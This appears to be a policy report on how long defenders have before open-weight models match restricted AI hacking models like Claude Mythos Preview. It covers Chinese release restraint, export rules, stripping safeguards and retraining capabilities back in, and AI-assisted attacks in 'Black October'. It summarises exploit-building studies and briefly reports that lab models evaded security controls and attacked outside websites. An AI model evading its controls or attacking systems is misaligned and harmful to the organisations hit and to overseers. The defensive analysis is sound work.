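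Commey's model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but in 2026 the release of GLM-5.3 gave both groups the same substitute on the same day. After that, the important difference was how quickly each group could use it. Commey acknowledges that his model excludes events that affect both groups at once. He also acknowledges that it treats a substitute as either adequate or not, whereas GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on only some tasks.

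The paper is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Nobody knows how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute for a restricted model, how many attackers would act only if the weights were public, or how long most defenders take to turn access into working protection. Without those figures, a developer that has delayed general access to its own model can't show that the delay made anyone safer.

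### Nonproliferation or adaptation

The policy dispute is whether governments should mainly try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading or prepare for them to spread. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI to fissile material and want states to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and the models companies offer would have safeguards against misuse.

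Supporters of restriction argue that controls can be worthwhile even if a powerful state gets around them, because they can still stop terrorist groups. Such groups can't train a frontier model themselves, and rival governments share an interest in keeping it that way. Publishing weights is also irreversible, while a government can relax a restriction that proves unnecessary. Operators of critical infrastructure often cannot stop old systems to patch them, so attackers with a new tool may have an advantage for years. This argument fits Commey's opportunistic attackers well, since they gain the most from publication.

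Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that falling costs will defeat nonproliferation controls. When only a few companies can train a dangerous model, a government can watch those companies. As the necessary computing power shrinks, it would have to watch ever more people using increasingly ordinary equipment, until enforcement became intrusive and unreliable. She proposes using the time before dangerous models become widely accessible, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences.

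In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for resilience. They say that controls that concentrate AI in a few companies create single points of failure, so one theft or leak can undo the protection everywhere. They would put more defences where attacks arrive. A model's safeguards cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can check messages for signs of fraud regardless of who or what wrote them. Such defences also work against misuse of open-weight models, whereas model safeguards do not.

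Both sides can cite Glasswing as evidence. Supporters of nonproliferation can point to the thousands of reported flaws still unpatched. Adaptation takes longer than the few months that restriction provided, so every additional month helps. Releasing the best model to everyone would also have given attackers exploits on the same day that maintainers received the reports. Supporters of adaptation can reply that the backlog comes from a shortage of people to fix flaws. Funding maintainers would shrink the backlog whether or not the model stayed restricted, and companies fixed thousands of their own flaws with a model already on sale.

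The second argument is stronger for flaws that ordinary models can find, because attackers can find them too, even if a better model is kept secret. The first argument is stronger for new exploits, where GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview. That argument is stronger still in biology, where defenders can't protect people overnight as they might with a software update, and may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine.

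Nonproliferation and adaptation are compatible for a closed model such as Mythos Preview, because restricting access to it allowed time to adapt. They conflict over open-weight models. A government that believes in nonproliferation would try to stop anyone from publishing a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, while one that believes in adaptation would expect somebody to publish such a model anyway and focus on defences.

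## What could keep an unrestricted successor from arriving?

An open-weight model that matches a restricted one can appear only if someone publishes its weights, and several of the companies most likely to do so began holding back in 2026. Between August and December, five Chinese developers delayed a release, kept weights private, reduced a model's hacking abilities or adopted rules for withholding future models. The Chinese government proposed export controls on model weights, and American-led chip controls were already limiting the computing power these companies could buy.

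None of this can undo the release of GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits and can still be run by anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted access to stronger models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Cyber. Open-weight models that match these could take much longer than 4.7 months to appear, because few organisations can afford frontier training and most of them now have a reason not to release the weights.

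### Chinese developers hold back

Z.ai was the first of the five. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. The delay gave defenders about a tenth more time to prepare.

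Alibaba's decision in November to release its new Qwen flagship without the weights, described by the reporters Ding and Anderson, could have a longer effect. The model will be an ordinary closed rival, rather than a possible unrestricted successor, for as long as Alibaba keeps the weights secret. Tencent and Moonshot AI still released their new models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but reduced their offensive abilities first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

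Developers may be withholding their weights for commercial or political reasons as well as for safety. A company that keeps its weights private can charge for every use of the model, and all five developers had received signals that Beijing was worried about AI risks. If their reasons are mainly commercial or political, the restraint could end when the market or the government's priorities change.

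### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's change of course is the most surprising. It apparently did no safety testing before publishing the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave the company a failing grade. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

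In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into three tiers. The table follows the summary in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Tier | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Risk analysis, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; staged release considered |
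| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model with mediocre overall scores can still reach L3 in one area, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). At L2, an internal ethics committee must approve releases, according to Inc. Russia. At L3, the company can delay the release, release a different model instead or limit some of the model's abilities. It assesses access through its own service separately, so it could withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it.

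A model's tier depends on how it compares with other models, which weakens the policy as a barrier to successors. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have fallen under L3 in April, when Mythos Preview was the frontier. By August it would have fallen under L2, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under the L1 rules. A capability can fall to a lower tier without becoming less dangerous, first because closed developers move ahead and then because a competitor publishes a model with the same capability.

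The policy could therefore stop DeepSeek from being the first to publish a frontier-level hacking model, but it is much less likely to stop a model four months behind. The committee could still refuse a model at L2, but outsiders can't easily predict when it would, because DeepSeek bases its red lines (the risks it will not accept) mainly on expert judgment, as *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports. The same article cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek has not yet announced that it is withholding any particular model.

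### China's draft export rule

A government rule could restrain all Chinese developers at once. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries, although news reports often call the draft an export ban.

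The ban most relevant to hacking covers AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would need only a licence, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft rules would require a licence for the weights of any general-purpose model that passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. By 20 October, no Chinese model had reached the first and only four had reached the second. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the second threshold. The top-ten threshold might have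 covered it, because that threshold counts specialised abilities as well as overall performance, and GLM-5.3 ranked second on a test of difficult software projects. But the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

Even if the rule had covered GLM-5.3, it would probably have let Z.ai publish the weights. The next table shows how the ministry would treat different uses of a model that needs a licence, according to its answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

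| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights openly | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Deploys a model whose technology is already public | Outside the controls |
| Deploys the model locally abroad, for example on a customer's machines | Needs a licence |
| Deploys it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Sells access through an online service | Outside the controls |

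The ministry says it aims to make open-source exports possible almost as soon as a company declares them. The ban on malicious-code technology may be the important exception, since an automatic licence presumably can't permit the export of something the catalogue prohibits. Regulators would have to decide whether a general-purpose model that writes exploits very well falls under the ban. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a technology's actual functions and intended use, which suggests that most general-purpose models would escape it. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

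The rule is still a draft. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes it as proposed. The ministries opened an earlier revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and put it into force on 15 July. If the AI rule moved at the same pace, it would take effect in late April 2027.

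A temporary duty to register exports has applied since 16 October, but it has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed theirs within a week, according to a state broadcaster's account relayed by IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the final rule. For now, the draft rule may lead to unrestricted successors being released sooner.

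Its longer-term effect depends on what Beijing wants. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argued in August that the government could already stop open-weight releases, by law or otherwise, and so must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A serious attack on Chinese infrastructure with a Chinese model might change that view. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) also warned that state support for open weights might not last. Registration would often give officials advance notice of a planned release.

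### Can a developer take hacking ability out?

A developer can make a published model less useful to attackers by leaving material on attacks out of its training data, or by skipping the practice that would make it good at them. This affects only the open-weight successor. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on attacks balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

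Making a model worse at hacking is difficult mainly because exploit writing seems to grow out of general coding skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, so it probably retains much of that skill. Ding and Anderson do not give test scores that show how much Moonshot or Tencent weakened their models' hacking ability.

Other people can also train the missing skill back in. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise in controlled environments, and anyone with another model's weights and enough computing power could try the same. If the model's results are checked automatically, the training doesn't need many human experts. The crucial unknown is how much the computing would cost. If it costs a few thousand dollars, removing the skill will delay criminals by weeks, but if it costs a large share of what the original training did, only a few groups will be able to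 do it.

Removing refusals is easier, because the model still has the skill. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, and after the release people published hundreds of versions without safeguards. The paper also discusses unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and designs that resist later tampering. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or can be bypassed, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them.

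OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss show how to check whether removing a capability works. Before releasing the model, the company retrained it for malicious tasks and measured the result. DeepSeek plans to test its models without the protections of its online service, which would show what a downloaded copy can do before anyone retrains it. A model whose hacking ability has been reduced could pass that test and still regain the ability after a month of retraining.

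Removal may work better in biology, where general reasoning can't easily replace missing facts about a laboratory procedure and answers are slow to check. That makes the method worth testing there, but nobody has yet shown that the Chinese developers' reductions extend to biology.

### Chips and copying

Export controls keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, as KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* notes. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so the controls delay both unrestricted successors and closed Chinese rivals, but don't affect American developers.

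ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that matching some restricted model takes 10²⁶ operations today. A company that could not increase its computing power would have to wait until training methods were five times as efficient. That would take about 18 months if efficiency triples each year and about eight months if it grows tenfold. Chip limits therefore delay companies from reaching any fixed level of ability but don't prevent them from getting there.

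Chip limits can also make the lag grow. In an invented example, a Chinese developer has a fifth of the leader's effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency. The leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, while the follower's grows only sixfold because it can't buy enough chips. The follower reaches the leader's present level in about 11 months. After a year, though, it has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute and needs about 15 more months to reach the level the leader has by then. The same pattern would appear whenever chip limits slow the follower's growth enough, but lag estimates up to the summer of 2026 show little sign of it.

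Defences against distillation can help maintain the gap, because copying reduces the computing and data a company needs. A closed developer can detect suspicious accounts, block them, or refuse requests that look like attempts to collect training material. Defences that don't stop the copying can still force a company to copy a weaker model, as they reportedly did when Z.ai switched from Fable to Claude Opus 4.6. But they have to work at every closed developer, since a company can copy whichever strong model is easiest to access. They also don't stop a company from improving its model through its own research.

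### American rules and pauses

The US government has so far done little about published weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In July, Microsoft, Palantir, Mistral AI and other companies signed an open letter calling for a strong open ecosystem in the United States. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

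An American rule could stop American companies, such as Amazon with its Ergo model, from publishing weights, but it would have much less power over a Chinese release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The US government could, for instance, forbid American cloud companies from offering Chinese models. That would inconvenience legitimate customers, but a criminal group that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them on its own machines.

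A pause at a closed developer mainly delays that developer's own successor model. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. A company that stops training or shelves a model after such an incident also denies defenders a stronger tool. Open-weight developers can keep training during the pause, which reduces their lag behind closed developers. The pause slows them only indirectly, by depriving them of a newer model to learn from.

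Any delay to OpenAI's flagships that autumn was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months. A much longer pause could have an odd side effect in China, where DeepSeek's strictest tier would start to apply to open-weight models if they caught up with the frontier.

### How many developers have to hold back?

All this restraint fails if one capable developer publishes anyway. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. Suppose that seven companies could each match a restricted model within a year, and that each has a 90% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven withhold them is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to about 21%.

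Those odds could improve if fewer companies can afford the training, or if one government order binds them all. With only three companies, an 80% chance of restraint at each gives a 51% chance that none publishes. Under a single order, the companies' decisions are no longer independent, so the overall chance is the chance that the order holds. The case against the assumption therefore rests mostly on rising training costs and a possible order from Beijing, and less on separate companies' voluntary policies, even sincere ones.

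A company that holds back its models can also lose business to companies that don't. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from American products to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more such models over the next year. Inc. Russia notes that customers who need to run a model on their own machines could turn to other suppliers if DeepSeek kept its best models closed.

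A company that releases an unrestricted successor need not be Chinese. The Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe, and ranked Mistral last. But a careless company would also have to be able to train a model at the required level, and few can. In exploit writing, open-weight developers were less than five months behind in August, so the current obstacles seem more likely to delay the next equally capable model than to prevent it.

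### Signs that the assumption is weakening

The clearest sign would be open-weight models falling further behind at hacking over several releases. Researchers would have to run the same private hacking tests on each release to measure the lag. Comparing it with the lag in general ability would help to explain the change. If open-weight models stayed about four months behind in general ability but fell a year behind at hacking, deliberate restraint would be the likely cause. If they fell further behind in both, a shortage of chips would be more plausible.

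Claude Mythos 5 is an early test of this assumption. Anthropic released it to vetted users on 9 June, so an open-weight equal would have arrived around 30 October if the interval had matched the one between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro later became the leading open-weight model in general ability, but Moonshot had reduced its hacking ability. A delay of a few weeks means little with only one earlier interval for comparison, but if no equal appears by the summer of 2027, that would be real evidence against the assumption.

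Retraining experiments could provide evidence sooner. If independent testers spent, say, $100,000 trying to restore the hacking skills of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and failed, their removal would look much more durable than it does now. The final Chinese catalogue will also matter, especially if it denies automatic licences to models that can write working exploits. DeepSeek's first decision to withhold a model's weights will matter too, provided no other company then publishes an equally capable one.

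## How much time do defenders have, and how should they plan?

Nine weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Epoch AI reported that the model had built Firefox exploits from Mozilla's security fixes. A fix is public as soon as a programmer adds it to Firefox's code, but users get it only with the next release.

In October, a series of serious flaws in widely used software also came to light, and a hacking group used a DeepSeek model to help it attack more than 200 organisations. Most of this had causes other than GLM-5.3.

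### From a published fix to an attack

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser and the public code changes made since its release. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose flaws it could exploit, and combine them into an attack that read a file from the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page. All six attacks succeeded, each taking 12 to 48 hours and costing roughly $1,000.

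The published fixes supplied only part of each attack. The model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw and used it to escape the browser's sandbox. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Because the attacks shared this flaw, the six successes are less independent than they look, and they don't show how well GLM-5.3 would do against a Firefox without it. But a model that can find a sandbox escape itself is more worrying than one that can only build attacks from published fixes.

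Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Anthropic had built a Chrome exploit with GLM-5.3-Flash, but it started from known flaws and had some human help. Chrome users seem to have been better protected than Firefox users in October, at least against this model.

Anthropic had run a similar study in June with its own models. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at N-days, flaws that the software's maker has disclosed and fixed but that remain on every device without the fix. Attackers used to need weeks to work back from a fix to an exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and the security company Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

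Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours, finishing the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the flaws and exploited two.

The team then tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, where the models had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It exploited eight, each time going from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine. Those eight cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model gained full control with any of the flaws. The results cast doubt on the ratings that many companies use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos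 Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

These figures make attacks look somewhat easier than they are. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards on its public models. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. GLM-5.3's task in October was harder in that it had to attack the whole browser and find the relevant fixes itself. But it needed only one working attack per release, whereas Xiao and colleagues counted successes for each flaw separately. The two studies can't be used to rank the models, but both indicate that anyone with a few thousand dollars can now do in days what took experts weeks.

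### The disclosures of October

The security company Hacktron counted five major incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October, and the month soon became known as "Black October". In one, eight keys of the Indian certificate authority eMudhra turned out to be compromised, though nobody has confirmed any malicious use. The other four were software flaws. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes the situation at the end of the month, including an earlier GitLab flaw that attackers were exploiting at the same time.

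| Software | Fix available | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP ("PHP2Shell", two flaws) | 21 October | An attempt on 17 October; 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, a compression tool | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws; few details |
| Plex Media Server (four flaws) | Early August | Currency miners and other malware on users' servers |
| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported |
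| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including some against Alpine Linux on 20 and 21 October |

PHP2Shell mattered most, since about 70% of websites run on PHP. Defenders found it with AI. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models under OpenAI's "Patch the Planet" initiative, while Google's security company Wiz used its own models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

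Someone leaked details of the exploit before a fix was ready, and OpenAI announced on the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, so far more people knew where to look. Volunteers had to do much of the patching. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

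Few of the attacks seem to have worked. A PHP2Shell exploit has to match its target's memory layout, so one that works on one server rarely works on another. Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. The worst case Hacktron reports is a campaign that took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP.

Hacktron also tested how well models could adapt the exploit to a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open models it tried all failed. An open-weight model may have been good enough to attack Firefox in October, but Hacktron's result suggests that at least some open models still couldn't exploit this flaw.

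### Which attacks involved open-weight models?

In the best-documented case, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda ran a campaign using ARTEX, a free harness that divides an intrusion among several AI agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek and also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

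Between 17 October and the end of the month, the group attacked foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American semiconductor and defence organisations, among others. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers worked inside nine of the networks. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including less certain cases. ARTEX could send more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person hacking by hand. But people still ran the operation. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show an operator instructing the agents in Chinese.

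The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 has similar evidence about other groups. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the firm obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. The number of attacks by such groups more than doubled after they began using AI for routine work. TeamT5 says the hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and refuses few requests. The firm had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

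The table compares these cases with others that people might attribute to open-weight models.

| Incident | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda's campaign | Mainly DeepSeek | CrowdStrike's analysis, with recovered transcripts |
| Exploit code by the group Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | TeamT5's research |
| Attack by the group Huapi on a Taiwanese company's email | Probably DeepSeek | TeamT5's judgment |
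| Break-in at ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Not named | Microsoft identified ARTEX, which works with many models |
| Takeover of 24 firewalls through PHP2Shell | Unknown | Signs of AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit |
| July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal models | OpenAI's own investigation |

None of these cases is tied to GLM-5.3. Even the DeepSeek cases are weaker evidence about downloadable weights than they may seem, because the hackers may have used DeepSeek's online service. If they did, the company could have closed their accounts, just as Anthropic or OpenAI could have. The cases are stronger evidence that a cheap model of moderate ability, in a good harness, is already useful to people who know how to hack.

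CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, and GLM-5.3's release is only one possible cause of the rest. Google's researchers had seen several groups using the ARTEX harness since late August, within days of the release, but ARTEX doesn't depend on any particular model. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but others had already copied it.

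### Has the harm been as bad as predicted?

In April, several people had predicted something much worse. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, thought such warnings exaggerated, but in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he accepted that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier fears about open models, such as those about biology. In the autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and that, over a month later, little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally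 released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Writing after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he thinks the second has not happened. He also points out that the Firefox exploit still needs a victim to visit the attacker's page, so finding it is only one step of an attack.

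The record up to the end of October supports Lambert on what happened after GLM-5.3's release, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened after a release in April. By late August, vetted partners had been repairing software for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* notes that in 2025 one such bug in a well-defended product would have been a "red-alert". A release in April would have given attackers a chance to exploit all 271 at once. Two months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and TeamT5's hackers were still using models much weaker than GLM-5.3.

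The events of October are poor evidence against Lambert for similar reasons. Researchers using closed models found PHP2Shell, and much of the danger came from a leak. For a fairer test, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a disaster, which they did not do in April. Almost anyone would count an attack that demonstrably used an open-weight model and put a hospital network or power grid out of service for days.

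Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that even billions of dollars in damage would not justify stopping open models in advance, because society can see criminal hacking happen and respond to it. That may hold for governments deciding whether to regulate, but it is less help to a hospital, which could be the first victim, attacked before society responds. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing hacking abilities, says he thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, but he expects states to train open-weight models like GLM and Kimi further until they are formidable weapons.

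### When should a defender be ready?

An organisation can plan without settling that argument. Lambert and Wiblin disagree mainly about how much harm being unprepared would do, and an organisation can include that harm in a calculation.

Suppose that each month of being ready before an unrestricted successor arrives costs an amount a, for example in staff and disruption, and that each month of being unready after it arrives costs b. Let F be the chance that the model has arrived by a given date. Putting off readiness by a day saves a day's worth of a if the model hasn't arrived yet, which has the probability 1 − F. It costs a day's worth of b if the model has arrived. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F) is greater than b × F, and the two are equal when:

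F = a / (a + b)

The organisation should therefore be ready on the date when the chance of arrival reaches a/(a + b). If each month of being late costs nine times as much as each month of being early, that chance is 1 in 10.

To turn the chance into a date, we need a forecast of the lag. As an illustration, we can take AISI's range of four to seven months for hacking and assume that a successor is certain to arrive in that range after a restricted model's announcement, with every time in the range equally likely. The chance that the successor has arrived reaches 10% at 4.3 months, so that is the date to be ready.

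The table also covers other cost ratios and a version with a 30% chance that no successor arrives within the planning period. In that version, the chance of arrival grows only 70% as fast.

| Cost of a late month | Be ready when the chance of arrival is | If a successor is certain | If there is a 30% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 50% | 5.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 3 times | 25% | 4.75 months | 5.1 months |
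| 9 times | 10% | 4.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 4.03 months | 4.04 months |

Doubts about whether the model will come hardly matter when being late is much worse than being early. A defender with the 9-to-1 ratio who thought there was only a 20% chance of a successor should still be ready within 5.5 months. Not preparing for this model would make sense only if that chance fell below 10%. The restraint that Chinese developers began to show in 2026 would have to become very reliable to justify not preparing.

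The rule also shows that being ready too late can be much worse than being ready too early. With the 9-to-1 ratio and a certain successor, a defender who is ready after 4.3 months has an expected loss of 1.35a. The expected loss is only slightly higher at four months, 1.5a, but rises to 13.5a at seven months. If being early and being late are equally bad, aiming for 5.5 months gives an expected loss of 0.75a, and missing that date by a month in either direction makes little difference.

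Uncertainty about the lag matters more than the chance that no successor arrives. AISI did not offer its range as a forecast, and a model could arrive after only three months. If arrival is equally likely at any time between 2 and 12 months, a defender with the 9-to-1 ratio should be ready within three months, and one with equal costs within seven. With a wider range, the first should prepare earlier and the second later.

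Real costs are also more complicated than a and b. A single break-in can cost more than a year of preparation, and a successor may catch up in some abilities before others, as GLM-5.3 did when it came close to Mythos Preview at exploits but not at complete attacks. An organisation can partly account for this by applying the rule to each measure separately. Turning on automatic updates too early costs very little, so the threshold is close to zero and there is no reason to wait. Replacing a hospital's working scanner too early costs much more, which justifies a later date.

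### Working back from that date

Being ready means that the repairs are already running on the organisation's machines. To find out when the work has to start, we subtract the time it takes:

start = date to be ready − time to find flaws − time to fix them − time to install the fixes

The next table uses invented durations, in months, for three kinds of organisation. The last two columns are measured from the announcement of the restricted model.

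| Organisation | Find | Fix | Install | Start if a late month costs 9 times as much | Start if the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with automatic updates | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 months after | 2.5 months after |
| Bank with much software of its own | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 months before | On the day |
| Hospital replacing old equipment | 3 | 9 | 12 | 19.7 months before | 18.5 months before |

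The bank and the hospital would have had to start before they knew the model existed. For the hospital, the disagreement about costs changes the answer by only a month or so, because the work takes two years. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems and medical devices as the most exposed for this reason. Many can be updated only during fixed maintenance windows, or depend on software that only the manufacturer may change.

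OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted users on 5 November 2026. On the 9-to-1 assumptions, defenders should be ready for an open-weight model of equal capability by about the middle of March 2027. To meet that date, the bank in the table should have started at the end of September 2026, and the hospital in March 2025. An organisation that starts a new project for each restricted model will usually be late, because the next model appears before the project is finished. Perma­nently shortening the three steps makes more sense.

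AI can greatly shorten the search for flaws and can help fix them. It helps less with installing the fixes, which involves other people's machines and schedules. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, written after GLM-5.3-Flash came out, likewise argues that models can find and repair flaws quickly, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part left.

PHP2Shell showed several ways that last step can stall. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists which versions had a fix on 22 October, the day after PHP published it. Current versions did, but PHP 8.1 and older got no official release, only code that others could build into packages, and one PHP version for Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no fix. People who ran PHP inside a ready-made WordPress or Drupal image had to wait for its maintainer to update it. Some retired versions will never get a fix, so their users have to move to a newer one.

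### When the window is already negative

For a single flaw, the window is likewise the time from when a user could have the fix to when attackers have an exploit. If the exploit comes first, the window is negative, and patching promptly isn't enough.

| Case | Exploit or attack | Fix reaches the user | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | First attempt on 17 October | 21 October at the earliest | −4 days or worse |
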